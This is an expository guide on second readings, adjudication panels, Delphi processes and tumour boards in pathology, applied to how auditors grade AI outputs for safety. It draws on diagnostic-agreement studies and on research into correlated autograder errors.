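Second opinions worked better on breast tissue because more of the errors there were independent. The pathologists in both studies worked alone, but they could still make the same errors, since a melanoma that closely resembles an ordinary mole will mislead most people who look at it.

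Suppose a proportion p of all pathologists would classify a particular slide correctly, and that every reading is simply right or wrong. The majority of three pathologists chosen at random will be right with this probability:

chance that the majority is right = 3p² − 2p³

| Pathologists who would read the slide correctly | Chance that a majority of three is right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 97% |
| 70% | 78% |
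| 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 22% |
| 10% | 3% |

Voting makes readings more accurate on slides that most pathologists get right and less accurate on slides that most get wrong. In the skin study, the share of readings that were too mild followed this pattern.

| Panel's diagnosis | Too mild, one reader | Too mild, second opinions on all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Class II | 62.8% | 65.8% |
| Class III | 54.1% | 54.9% |
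| Class IV | 48.1% | 47.7% |
| Class V | 27.9% | 26.0% |

Voting made the result slightly worse where more than half of the single readings were too mild, and slightly better where fewer than half were. Each change is small compared with its margin of error, but is in the direction the formula predicts. Over-interpretation did not exceed 12.5% in any class, so pathologists who over-interpreted a slide were usually outnumbered, and voting removed about half of these errors.

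The class V results also show roughly how much error the readers shared. If every reader had the same 27.9% chance of misreading every class V slide, voting would have reduced the error rate to 19.0%. It fell only to 26.0%, so the errors must have been concentrated on slides that many readers misread.

*Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* suggests where such shared errors come from. Pathologists judge a mole by features such as its width, its symmetry and how abnormal its nuclei look. These features have no natural cutoff, so each pathologist has to decide how much abnormality is enough. If most of them set a stricter cutoff than the panel did, extra votes will only confirm it.

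The panel may also have been too quick to call lesions severe. If the researchers had scored the trios against the participants' own most common answer instead of the panel's, second opinions would have looked far more effective, because the majority of a small group tends to match the majority of the large group it came from.

Agreement, measured by kappa, rose by 0.13 in both studies, but misclassification fell by 6.6 percentage points in the breast study and only 3.1 in the skin study. In the breast study, kappa was 0.58 between two single pathologists reading the same slide and 0.71 between the final diagnoses of two separate trios. In the skin study, it rose from 0.42 to 0.55. An auditor who sees kappa rise after introducing second reads therefore can't tell from the size of that rise how much accuracy has improved.

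### Choosing the second reader

If readers share an error, a second reader has to see the case differently to correct it. The skin study compared general pathologists with skin specialists.

| First reader | Second reader | Third reader, if needed | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | – | – | 52.8% |
| General | General | General | 50.1% |
| General | General | Specialist | 46.0% |
| General | Specialist | Specialist | 40.7% |
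| Specialist | – | – | 40.5% |
| Specialist | Specialist | Specialist | 36.7% |

Under-interpretation fell from 46.7% to 37.4% when specialists were added to a general pathologist's reading, but not when other general pathologists were added. But one specialist alone did as well as a general pathologist backed by two specialists, with far fewer readings. A department with enough specialists would be more efficient if it sent these slides directly to them.

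The Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses* summarises research on more than 20,000 breast and skin cancer diagnoses that found a similar limit. Combining doctors' opinions beat the best doctor in the group only when all of them were about equally accurate, and did worse when their abilities differed too much. In the breast simulation, abilities differed modestly, and second opinions from the whole mixed group (18.1% misclassified) beat a single high-volume pathologist (21.5%).

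Both simulations rearranged existing readings, but Pu, Shui and colleagues (2019) collected new ones in *External quality assessment (EQA) program for the immunohistochemical detection*. Forty-one Chinese laboratories stained and scored 11 breast cancer samples for proteins that help doctors choose a treatment. Twelve experienced pathologists then rescored the slides without knowing the first results. Agreement with the reference scores rose from 80.9% to 90.9%.

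In the most interesting sample, 1 to 10% of the tumour cell nuclei contained the progesterone receptor, one of these proteins. At first, 34 of the 41 laboratories scored it too low, which in practice could deny a patient hormone treatment. After the second readings, 19 results were still wrong. A vote among the laboratories would almost certainly have confirmed the mistake, so the improvement probably came from the second readers' greater experience. However, some of these readers may have had an advantage because they came from the centres that had set the reference scores.

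### What second reads cost

*Second opinion strategies in breast pathology* (2018) estimated the effects of nine second-opinion policies for American breast biopsies in the year after the biopsy. Getting a second opinion on every biopsy would raise the share of diagnoses that matched the reference from 92.2% to 95.1%, a net gain of about one correct diagnosis for every 35 biopsies. This is less than half the gain in the test set, because ordinary practice has fewer hard cases.

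The cheapest policy required a second opinion only when the first diagnosis was atypia, DCIS or invasive cancer. It cut the projected cost of care by $142 million, or about 2%, from $6.049 billion to $5.907 billion. It also reduced over-treatment from 4.7% to 1.8%, so much of the saving presumably came from avoiding unnecessary operations and follow-up.

The one-year limit may make this policy look better than it is. The second reader never sees biopsies that the first pathologist called benign. If one of them contained cancer, much of the cost of treating it later would fall outside that year.

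Many of the errors that a second read finds also do no harm. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality reports that pathologists found 195 errors in Raab's five-year review of randomly chosen cases. Follow-up linked 11 of the reviewed cases to harm, which was minimal or mild in nine and moderate in two. The number of errors found is therefore a poor measure of a review programme's value.

### The running example with a second read

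An auditor can use the two graders from the earlier example to estimate the same trade-offs for AI outputs. Each has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and 50 of the 1,000 outputs are unsafe. Suppose again that their errors are independent, and that a third, equally skilled grader decides whenever the first two disagree.

| Outputs read twice | Unsafe outputs missed | Safe outputs flagged | Extra readings |
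|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 47.5 | 0 |
| All | 5.2 | 6.9 | 1,106 |
| Only flagged outputs | 11.6 | 4.6 | 141 |
| Only unflagged outputs | 3.6 | 49.8 | 966 |

If two graders read every output and a third settles disagreements, they miss an unsafe output only when at least two of the three would pass it. The chance of that is (3 × 0.20² × 0.80) + 0.20³ = 10.4%, or 5.2 of the 50 unsafe outputs. The extra work is 1,000 second readings and about 106 third readings.

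Reading only the flagged outputs a second time takes little work and removes most of the false alarms, but it also overturns some correct flags. The first grader flags 40 unsafe outputs, and the next two graders both pass 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of them, or 1.6. These are in addition to the 10 that the first grader missed, which nobody reads again. The skin study had the same problem with severe diagnoses, on a larger scale.

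Reading only the unflagged outputs a second time reduces the number of missed unsafe outputs. The later graders both flag 0.80 × 0.80 = 64% of the ten missed outputs, which leaves 3.6. This is fewer than when everything is read twice, because no one can overturn a correct flag. The policy removes no false alarms, however, and adds about two.

Developers might prefer to recheck flags because it takes less work. Removing one false alarm takes about three extra readings, while recovering one missed unsafe output takes about 150. At 20 minutes a reading, rechecking the flags would take about 47 hours and rechecking the passes about 322.

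All of this assumes that graders make errors independently. Suppose instead that they all miss the same ten unsafe outputs, perhaps because the danger depends on a technical detail none of them knows, and all catch the other 40. Each grader's sensitivity is still 80%. Their errors on safe outputs are still independent, so second reads remove as many false alarms as before. But second reads recover none of the ten missed outputs, whichever policy the auditor chooses.

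The graders now agree on all 50 unsafe outputs, including the ten they all get wrong, so their raw agreement rises from 89.4% to 91.0%. Kappa rises as well:

kappa = (0.90975 − 0.84031) / (1 − 0.84031) ≈ 0.43

With independent errors it was 0.33. The graders look more reliable when a second grader is least able to find what the first one missed.

Real graders will usually fall somewhere in between. If they all miss the same five outputs and make independent errors on the other 45, reading everything twice reduces the misses from 10 to about 6.5.

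### Autograders as second graders

An autograder would greatly reduce the human effort needed for second reads. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* tested a similar arrangement on photographs of the back of the eye. The researchers reconstructed double readings from existing labels, as Elmore's team had, but replaced one of the first two readers with an AI system and had a human settle disagreements. This substantially reduced the number of repeated human readings. Readings stayed reliable for two diseases, but for a third, age-related macular degeneration, reliability depended on which human readers worked with the AI.

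In the running example, an autograder with the same skill as the human graders could do all 1,000 second reads, leaving only the 106 disagreements for people. A sensitivity of 80% is realistic, since the autograders Bentley and colleagues tested performed at about that level. It is much less certain that an autograder's errors are independent of the human graders'.

Research on groups of autograders gives reason for caution, because their errors can overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from or contradicts the other. The reference answer to each of the 1,000 questions was the most common answer from 100 people. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. It would have been right about 94% of the time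 if their errors had been independent. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

Kohli converts this overlap into an effective number of independent graders:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of graders and r is the average correlation between their errors. The nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent graders. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent graders across three sets of questions, so they shared errors too, but less than the models did.

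Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that models from different companies still tend to make the same errors. Three strong models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had an average error correlation of 0.60 on a safety dataset, where the task was to pick the better of two responses. Together, they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent graders. Individually, the models were right 71% of the time on average, while their majority vote was right 68% of the time. Voting slightly lowered accuracy, as it did with the skin slides, presumably because most of the models were wrong on the same items.

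Adding five weaker, openly available models to a group of six strong ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 67.3% to 71.3% on the safety dataset, where the two kinds of model were about equally accurate. On another dataset, where the strong models were far more accurate than the weaker ones, the mixed group scored 91.5%, while the three strong models from different companies scored 93.3%. This fits the Max Planck Society's point that a different opinion is most useful when it comes from a doctor about as accurate as the rest of the group.

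Hossain and colleagues caution that the effective number measures how much independent information the votes contain and does not predict how accurate the majority will be. An auditor who wants to use an autograder as a second grader should therefore test it on outputs with reference grades. The auditor should look mainly at how many unsafe outputs the autograder flags among those that people missed, because its overall accuracy can be high even if it misses the same outputs people do.

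### A rule for choosing what to read again

When there are only two possible grades, rechecking outputs that received one grade can only move them to the other. The auditor should therefore decide which error is worse and recheck the outputs where that error could occur. If missing a dangerous output is worse than flagging a safe one, the auditor should recheck the outputs that graders passed.

In the running example, rechecking only the flagged outputs removes about 43 false alarms and adds 1.6 misses. Leaving aside the cost of the readings, this is worthwhile only if one missed unsafe output does less harm than about 27 false alarms. That could be true of mildly rude replies, but hardly of usable instructions for a weapon. False alarms mostly hurt the developer, for example by delaying a release, but much of the harm from a missed danger falls on the public. A developer that considers only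 the harm to itself will therefore recheck too many flags and too few passes.

Rechecking every pass soon takes too many readings as unsafe outputs get rarer. If only 1% of the outputs in the example were unsafe, recovering one missed output would take about 770 extra readings instead of 150. The auditor can reduce this number by first rechecking the passes most likely to be wrong: those graded next to the cutoff, those the first grader was unsure about, and those an autograder flagged. Suppose that in the original example, 200 of the passed outputs fall into at least one of these groups and include seven of the ten missed unsafe outputs. Rechecking those 200 would recover about 4.5 of the seven with 215 readings, or about 48 readings each.

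Before paying for more readings, the auditor should find out whether the graders tend to miss the same unsafe outputs. To test this, three graders can independently grade 50 outputs that a separate panel has judged unsafe, or to which experts have added a known danger. If their errors are independent and each has a sensitivity of 80%, all three would flag about 26 of the outputs, two would flag 19, one would flag 5, and fewer than one would be missed by all three. The chance of three or more outputs going unflagged would be less than 1%, so that result would be good evidence that the graders share a blind spot.

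If the misses are mostly independent, another grader with similar skills is enough. If the graders miss the same things, the money is better spent on someone with different expertise, or on evidence the first graders lacked, such as a checked calculation. The auditor should also give the random sample used to estimate the error rate to someone with different expertise, because a pass won't be flagged as suspicious if every grader and the autograder overlook the danger in it.

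## Settling disagreements by third reader, panel or tumour board

When two readings still conflict after a second read, someone has to choose the diagnosis that goes into the report. This is called adjudication, and researchers have no standard procedure for it. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 167 sets of eye images that researchers had used to test AI systems. When graders disagreed about an image, some teams took a majority vote, some discussed it or passed it round again until everyone agreed, and others asked a senior doctor to decide.

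The procedure for settling a disagreement can determine the final diagnosis. Suppose a needle biopsy of the breast contains a patch of abnormal cells about two millimetres across, close to the conventional border between atypia and DCIS. A general pathologist reads it as atypia, the department's breast specialist reads it as DCIS, and a third pathologist, another generalist, reads it as benign.

### Voting or deferring to an expert

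A majority vote can't settle this case, because each pathologist chose a different category. Taking the middle reading, as Elmore's and Kerr's teams did, gives atypia, although only one of the three chose it. This method works only when the categories have an order, which different kinds of tumour don't.

Some researchers drop such cases. In *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy*, three ophthalmologists graded 1,001 eyes for diabetic damage on a five-level scale, and the researchers excluded any eye that received three different grades. This removes some of the hardest cases, so software tested on the rest will probably look better than it is.

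With only two categories, three votes always produce a majority, but that majority may be weak. *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists* reduced a longer scale to whether a patient's eye disease was serious enough for referral. Three specialists agreed on 309 patients and split two to one on 26. An AI system's answers matched the majority on 12 of those 26 and the minority on 14, so they did not support the majority's answers.

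A flag can require more or fewer than two votes. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) tested majority and quorum rules on mammograms. Under a quorum rule, the patient returns for more tests if at least a set number of radiologists recommend it. Both kinds of rule caught more cancers than single radiologists did, with fewer false alarms. The table shows how the quorum would affect the results of a panel of three graders from the running example, each with 80% sensitivity, 95% specificity and independent errors.

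| Flags needed out of three | Unsafe outputs missed | Safe outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Two | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| Three | 48.8% | 0.01% |

An auditor who fears missed dangers far more than false alarms might therefore prefer a quorum of one.

Deferring to the senior expert is quicker and makes one person clearly responsible. In the disputed biopsy, the diagnosis would be DCIS. But a department that always defers can't easily find out whether its expert is right. In *Intergrader Agreement on Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy Severity*, a senior specialist settled two junior doctors' disagreements at weekly meetings. After eight meetings, the junior doctors' kappa for disease severity was 0.91. They may have learned to grade alike by copying the specialist's habits, including any bad ones.

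### When a group beats its best member

Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, combined diagnoses that doctors and medical students had made independently for online cases. Groups of non-specialists were more accurate than individual specialists working on cases in their own field. In the skin simulation described earlier, by contrast, one skin specialist made fewer errors than three general pathologists.

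The size of the skill gap may explain the difference. Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues (2018), in *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, used two sets of readings in which chiropractors and radiologists had looked for serious abnormalities in images of the lower back. In one, 13 people had each read the same 300 X-rays. In the other, 14 people had read MRI scans, with four or five people to each set of 100. The researchers formed simulated groups and took the majority answer for each image. They scored accuracy with Youden's index:

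Youden's index = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A perfect reader scores 1, and one whose answers carry no information scores 0.

For the X-rays, every simulated group scored higher than its average member. The largest gain came with the move from one person to three. Groups of three or five did better mostly because they raised fewer false alarms, and they didn't reliably find more abnormalities than their average member.

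It was harder for the majority to beat the group's best member. Kurvers and colleagues identified the best reader in each group of three on 70% of the images, then compared the group with that person on the other 30% so that luck would not count as skill. The majority tended to win when the members' indexes differed by less than about 0.17 on average, and to lose when they differed by more. The Max Planck Society describes earlier research on breast and skin cancer that found the same pattern.

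A majority vote can be more or less accurate than its best member, depending on how accurate the others are. Suppose one grader is right about 95% of outputs, whether safe or unsafe, and two colleagues are right about 90%. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 98.1% of the time. If the colleagues are right only 75% of the time, the majority is right 91.9% of the time, which is worse than the best grader alone, because the two weaker graders outvote the best one too often. The department with the disputed biopsy therefore needs to know how its three pathologists scored on a test set. If the specialist scored much higher than the others, it should report DCIS. If the three scored about the same, the middle reading is the safer choice.

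### Weighting graders by their error rates

Statistical models offer a compromise between giving everyone an equal vote and trusting one person. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published the classic version in 1979. It starts by treating the majority answers as correct and counts how often each grader gave each grade to the outputs in each category. It then uses those error rates to recalculate how likely each output is to belong to each category, and repeats both steps until the figures stop changing:

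probability of a category ∝ share of outputs in it × the chance, for each grader, of giving the grade they gave if that category is correct

Suppose 20% of outputs are unsafe. Grader A catches 80% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of safe outputs. Graders B and C each catch 60% and wrongly flag 10%. If A flags an output that B and C pass, the majority calls it safe. Under the model, the probability that an output is unsafe and receives these three grades is 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.0256, and the probability that it is safe and receives them is 0.80 × 0.01 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.0065. The output therefore has about an 80% chance of being unsafe.

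Dawid and Skene's method then gives each output its most likely category. In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) keep the probabilities instead, so an AI model gets partial credit for an answer that might be correct. They want the ranking of AI models to change little when different people do the grading, and they tested this by repeatedly leaving out some of the graders.

STABLEVAL improved the stability of rankings most when graders often disagreed. In one dataset, 65 people graded six models' answers and were unanimous on only 16.6% of responses. When the researchers left out some graders, a model's rank typically moved by 0.26 places under majority voting, 0.22 under Dawid and Skene's method and 0.20 under STABLEVAL. With all graders included, STABLEVAL and majority voting ranked the six models in the same order. In a set of abusive conversations where 78% of grades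 were unanimous, leaving out graders did not change the rankings under any of the three methods. In a small set of medical summaries with two graders, STABLEVAL's rankings were slightly less stable than those from majority voting.

Bonagiri and colleagues also ran simulations with known correct answers. Dawid and Skene's method gave the most accurate scores in every setting. With only three grades per output, STABLEVAL's scores were less accurate than those from a simple majority vote, which is a drawback for safety evaluations that use three experts.

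Both statistical methods assume that graders make errors independently, so an auditor should apply them to grades given before any discussion. They also estimate each grader's reliability mainly from agreement with the other graders. If one chemist sees a danger that everyone else keeps missing, the methods will overestimate how often the chemist raises false alarms and give the warnings too little weight. An auditor can use these methods to rank AI models over many outputs, but should not use them to overrule a lone expert who flags an output as dangerous. Reference grades or seeded cases with known answers would give a better estimate of each grader's error rates.

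### Discussion and the Delphi method

A vote can't correct a misunderstanding. In the disputed biopsy, the third pathologist may have overlooked the abnormal patch, and the specialist may have measured two neighbouring ducts as one. A consensus conference, where the readers examine the slide together until they agree, could reveal both errors in a few minutes. But if the specialist speaks first, the others may go along, and the report will record that three pathologists agreed on DCIS. Kurvers and colleagues warn that discussion can lead to groupthink, obedience to authority and members leaving the work to others. They tested only pooling, so they didn't know whether discussion would have been more accurate for their images.

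Pathologists also hold consensus conferences to agree on diagnostic rules. *The Genitourinary Pathology Society and International Society of Urological Pathology* describes two traditions in its field. In one, experts and ordinary pathologists meet and vote on proposals. In the other, a small group writes a paper and revises it after comments from more experts, without a formal vote to record how far they agreed. The paper itself used a third approach, a modified Delphi process.

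In a Delphi process, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The answers are anonymous, which keeps a famous expert's opinion from counting for more. In *Histopathology reporting of temporal artery biopsy specimens for giant cell arteritis*, participants rated statements on a nine-point scale. For each statement that did not reach 70% agreement, they received their own rating, the spread of everyone's ratings and the anonymous comments. Modified Delphi processes often add a meeting.

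In *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, Handels, Wolfs and colleagues (2014) tried a modified Delphi procedure on 11 patients at a Dutch memory clinic. Three doctors separately judged how impaired each patient was, what the cause was and how the condition had changed over two years. After the software locked their answers, the doctors met to discuss the patients they had disagreed about. A facilitator made sure everyone could speak and asked for reasons.

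Average agreement rose from 52% to 94%, but the doctors' average confidence stayed at 85%. Some of the rise may have come from lenient scoring, because the team counted a mixture of Alzheimer's and vascular disease as a match for either one. Two doctors still disagreed with a third about the cause in one patient. The study had no independent answers to check the diagnoses against, so it can't show whether the discussions made them more accurate.

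Even a large panel can split on hard cases. Afrouzian, Kozakowski and colleagues (2023), in *Delphi*, worked with 23 kidney pathologists from five continents on a condition that damages small blood vessels in transplanted kidneys. Over nine anonymous rounds, the panel cut 338 suggested items to 24 diagnostic criteria and eight alternative diagnoses. During those rounds, it tried its shortened list on 37 biopsies. Three-quarters of the pathologists agreed on three-quarters of the cases, but the panel split 12 to 11 on four.

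The facilitator can influence the result of such a process even though it is anonymous. When one important sign received too few votes to stay on the list, the facilitator changed that round's cut-off to keep it. That may have been medically sound, but an auditor should set cut-offs in advance and record any change.

For the breast biopsy, a modified Delphi would start with three locked readings and the reasons for each. The third pathologist could look again, notice the missed patch and change the reading to atypia without admitting the mistake in front of colleagues. The specialist might still insist that the two ducts form a single patch. The panel would then report atypia, by two votes to one, and include the specialist's objection.

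### What a tumour board adds and loses

A tumour board brings in evidence that isn't on the slide. Suppose the radiologist shows that the calcium specks in this woman's breast spread over three centimetres, and that the needle sampled only a small part of them. The surgeon says the whole area should come out whether the sample shows atypia or DCIS. The board can then recommend the operation without settling which it is, and the larger specimen will give the pathologists much more tissue to examine.

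Shamash, Ansell and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of a supranetwork multidisciplinary team (SMDT) on decision-making*, describe cases from a British board for germ cell tumours, most of which start in the testicles. In 20 patients, the original scan report described a growing mass as advancing cancer. The board compared the scans with blood tests, which showed falling tumour markers. It concluded that the cancer was probably responding to treatment despite the growth, and referred the patients directly for surgery.

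A tumour board's reading of a slide is less independent. A pathologist who has heard that the scan looks malignant may lean towards cancer on a borderline slide. If the board then treats the slide as confirming the scan, it counts the scan twice. Discussing treatment can also influence how members read a borderline slide, as in the dispute over the breast study. Handels and colleagues found that a person's own earlier answer can have this effect too. Doctors in their study rated the influence of their first diagnosis on their final one at 5.7 out of 10.

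### How often boards change the diagnosis

Garcia, Spruill and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of a Second Opinion for Breast Cancer Patients*, reviewed the records of 70 patients diagnosed with breast cancer at other hospitals who sought a second opinion at the Medical University of South Carolina between August 2015 and March 2016. Specialists re-examined the slides and scans, and a weekly tumour board discussed each patient.

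The pathological diagnosis changed for 14 patients (20%). Seven changes were to the tumour's type, four to its grade and two to its size, and one was from invasive cancer to DCIS. Including changes based on scans and new biopsies, the diagnosis changed for 30 patients (43%). Doctors took 30 additional biopsies from 25 patients and found further cancer in 16 of them.

Larger studies report lower rates. Shamash and colleagues studied a board whose specialists reviewed the pathology of 790 cases over ten years and changed something in 75 (9.5%). Twenty of those changes were to the tumour's stage, and five (0.6% of all reviews) were complete changes of diagnosis. Garcia and colleagues cite a study by Charara and colleagues in which only six of 503 board cases had a change in pathology.

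The studies differ too much in their patients and in what they count as a change for these figures to give a single rate. Only six of the 70 South Carolina patients had received their first opinion at an academic medical centre, so there may have been more to correct. In *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists*, 56% of 121 reviews for a melanoma team differed in some way from the first diagnosis, but only 27.3% led to a relevant change in the patient's care. In *Changes in multidisciplinary team decisions*, revised pathology changed the care of 5% of head and neck patients. That figure is probably too low, because the referring hospital had already sent its hardest slides for separate review.

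A changed diagnosis doesn't prove that the second reading was right, and Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that only the tumour's later behaviour could show which reading was more accurate. It also doesn't prove that the meeting caused the change, because the study compared the first hospital's pathology report with its own specialists' report. The 20% figure therefore mainly measures the effect of a specialist second read. To measure what the discussion adds, researchers would need to record the specialists' opinions immediately before the meeting and again afterwards.

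A new tissue sample is stronger evidence than another opinion on an existing one. The 16 patients with further cancer had samples that the first hospital never took. In *The impact of the multidisciplinary tumor board (MDTB)*, a board for pancreatic disease changed 54 of 249 new diagnoses. In 18 of these, the board decided from the scans that an apparently benign condition was a tumour, and later examination of tissue confirmed it. Changes from tumour to benign disease are harder to check, because doctors then have less reason to operate.

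Patients' survival would be a better test of a board's value, but the evidence is mixed. Shamash and colleagues credit their board with better outcomes. Among patients with a good prognosis at the smaller hospitals, five-year survival rose from 87.8% to 93.3% between the first and second halves of the study, but the share alive after two years without their disease advancing fell from 86.8% to 76.9%. The later group had only 41 patients, and treatments also changed.

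### A panel for disputed safety grades

For AI outputs, the modified Delphi is the best method, because experts answer independently but can still correct misunderstandings. A tumour board's wider information is also useful, but it should come later. The panel should review every output whose first two grades fall on opposite sides of the release cutoff or differ by two points or more.

The panel should also grade some outputs that nobody disputes. In *Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography*, the researchers sent outside graders the disputed eye images mixed with a similar number of undisputed ones, so the graders couldn't tell which were in dispute. Doing the same with AI outputs would stop panel members from looking for a compromise on every item and show how often they reject a grade that both original graders agreed on.

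The panel should have three voting members, all experts in the subject who did not give the original grades. Their scores on the test set should be close enough that two weaker members won't routinely outvote a much better one. A facilitator runs the meeting but does not vote. The original graders can explain their reasons in writing, and the developer's staff can answer factual questions, such as which tools the model had, but neither group should vote.

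An autograder could contribute a written opinion. Science of Intelligence's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups combining people and AI models were the most accurate because the two make different mistakes. That research concerned medical diagnosis, so an autograder should pass the test described for second graders before it gets a vote.

Panel members start with the same materials as a second grader, and they also grade alone and lock their answers. Only then do they see the original grades and reasons without names, any autograder opinion, and the results of any fact checks.

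Information about safeguards, likely users and the planned release date corresponds to the treatment plan at a tumour board. The people deciding on release need it, but the panel should finish grading before seeing it. Otherwise, a member might give a dangerous answer a mild grade because a filter will probably block it, and the decision-makers might then remove the filter because the grade was mild.

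The facilitator first reads out the reasons for each grade without naming the graders. Members then speak in order from most junior to most senior, and each points to the passage that supports their view before arguing for a grade. This order is meant to limit deference to senior members, but none of the studies above tested it. Everyone then grades again in private. In the study by Handels and colleagues, doctors needed about nine minutes to discuss each disputed patient. At that rate, 60 disputed outputs would take roughly nine hours, and long transcripts would take more.

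The final grade is the one most members give the second time they grade, or the middle one if all three differ. But members can share blind spots, so if any member names a specific danger that someone can check safely, the panel has to wait for the check before it passes the output.

Suppose two graders give an answer about laboratory methods 1 and 3 on the uplift scale. They disagree about one step, which the first grader assumed anyone could find with a simple web search. The facilitator asks someone to search for it, and they don't find it. The record might look like this:

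| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Original grades | 1 and 3 |
| Panel's first grades | 1, 1 and 3 |
| New evidence | A 30-minute search did not find the step |
| Panel's second grades | 2, 3 and 3 |
| Final grade | 3, by two votes to one |
| Dissent | "An expert would have worked this step out quickly" |

A majority vote on the panel's first grades would have given a grade of 1. Those grades stay in the record, so readers can see that the search changed the result. After the meeting, the facilitator checks the record and sends it to every member for correction. Shamash and colleagues' board circulates its verified decisions to all its hospitals within three days, which would be a reasonable deadline here too.

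The dissent needs to reach the people deciding on release, because a Delphi process can hide unusual opinions that turn out to be right. *Diagnosis of vocal cord dysfunction / inducible laryngeal obstruction*, a plan for a Delphi study, proposes listing all the responses and publishing plausible views that did not reach agreement. A developer may have to keep the details of a weapons-related objection secret, but it can publish how many final grades had a dissent and in which direction.

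The auditor should also record which members change their grades between the two votes. If members change their grades after a fact check, the discussion is probably useful. If they nearly always move towards the same colleague's grade, the panel is using several people's time to defer to one of them.

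## When experts disagree on principle

A panel can settle a disagreement when one grader has overlooked a crisis line or assumed that a laboratory step is easy to find online. It has more trouble when the graders agree on what a response contains but not on what a good response should contain. Similarly, two pathologists can settle a dispute over a ductal lesion by measuring the patch again only if both accept the two-millimetre convention.

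Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, argue that psychiatrists disagree about chatbots largely for reasons of principle, and that averaging their grades hides the dispute without resolving it. They measured the disagreement and then interviewed the graders about it, so we can examine its causes more closely than most agreement studies allow.

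### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with conditions such as depression, psychosis, addiction and ADHD. They varied how serious the condition was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90 messages, which gave 360 responses.

Three certified psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, spent 90 minutes together reviewing the rubric, grading practice examples and discussing their differences. Each then graded every response alone, without knowing which model had written it, on eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The table shows the average scores from psychiatrists A, B and C, with the ICC (the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses) and Krippendorff's alpha.

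| Factor | A | B | C | ICC | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 | 0.062 |
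| Actionability and encouragement | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 | 0.209 |

Jafari and colleagues count any ICC below 0.40 as poor, and no factor reached 0.40. The lowest ICC was for boundaries, which covers how clearly a response explains the limits of an AI's role. The ICC for all eight factors combined was 0.269.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about some of the most dangerous subjects. Their scores for responses about suicidal thoughts were typically 0.60 points from the group's average, compared with 0.46 for responses about ADHD. That difference is small on a five-point scale, and responses that might reinforce hallucinations divided the psychiatrists just as much as those about suicide. The pattern was much stronger among the ten most divisive responses. Seven of them were about suicide or self-harm, compared with a fifth of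 all responses.

In the interviews, each psychiatrist described a different outlook. A looked first for anything that could hurt the user and didn't penalise a response for missing a chance to do more. B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold response a failure if it made the user close the chat. C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot usually can't know.

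They differed most sharply over boundaries. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses (92%) and told the interviewer that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would have helped. They argue that agreement would have required one psychiatrist to abandon a defensible clinical philosophy, and that longer training might only have taught the three to conform. They also question whether there was a correct answer. As B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response."

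### A strict grader or a different principle

The study had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so nobody can separate the outlook from the person. A may have given high scores because A focuses on direct harm, or because A is lenient about everything. A's interview supports the first explanation, but it took place after the grading, and people can find a coherent reason for scores they gave out of habit. A better test would recruit, say, nine psychiatrists, three for each outlook, and have them state their outlook before grading. If those who shared an outlook differed from one another as much as from everyone else, outlook would explain little.

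The disagreement extends beyond these three people. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) reports that the researchers later polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a professional meeting, whose answers on safety, empathy and correctness split almost evenly. But vague answer options can also produce an even split, so the poll doesn't show that the psychiatrists differed on principle.

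The low ICCs also exaggerate the disagreement, because an ICC falls when the responses being scored are similar in quality. Most of these responses were fairly good, with A's averages all between 3.8 and 4.5. Across the whole set, a score was typically only about half a point from the psychiatrists' average.

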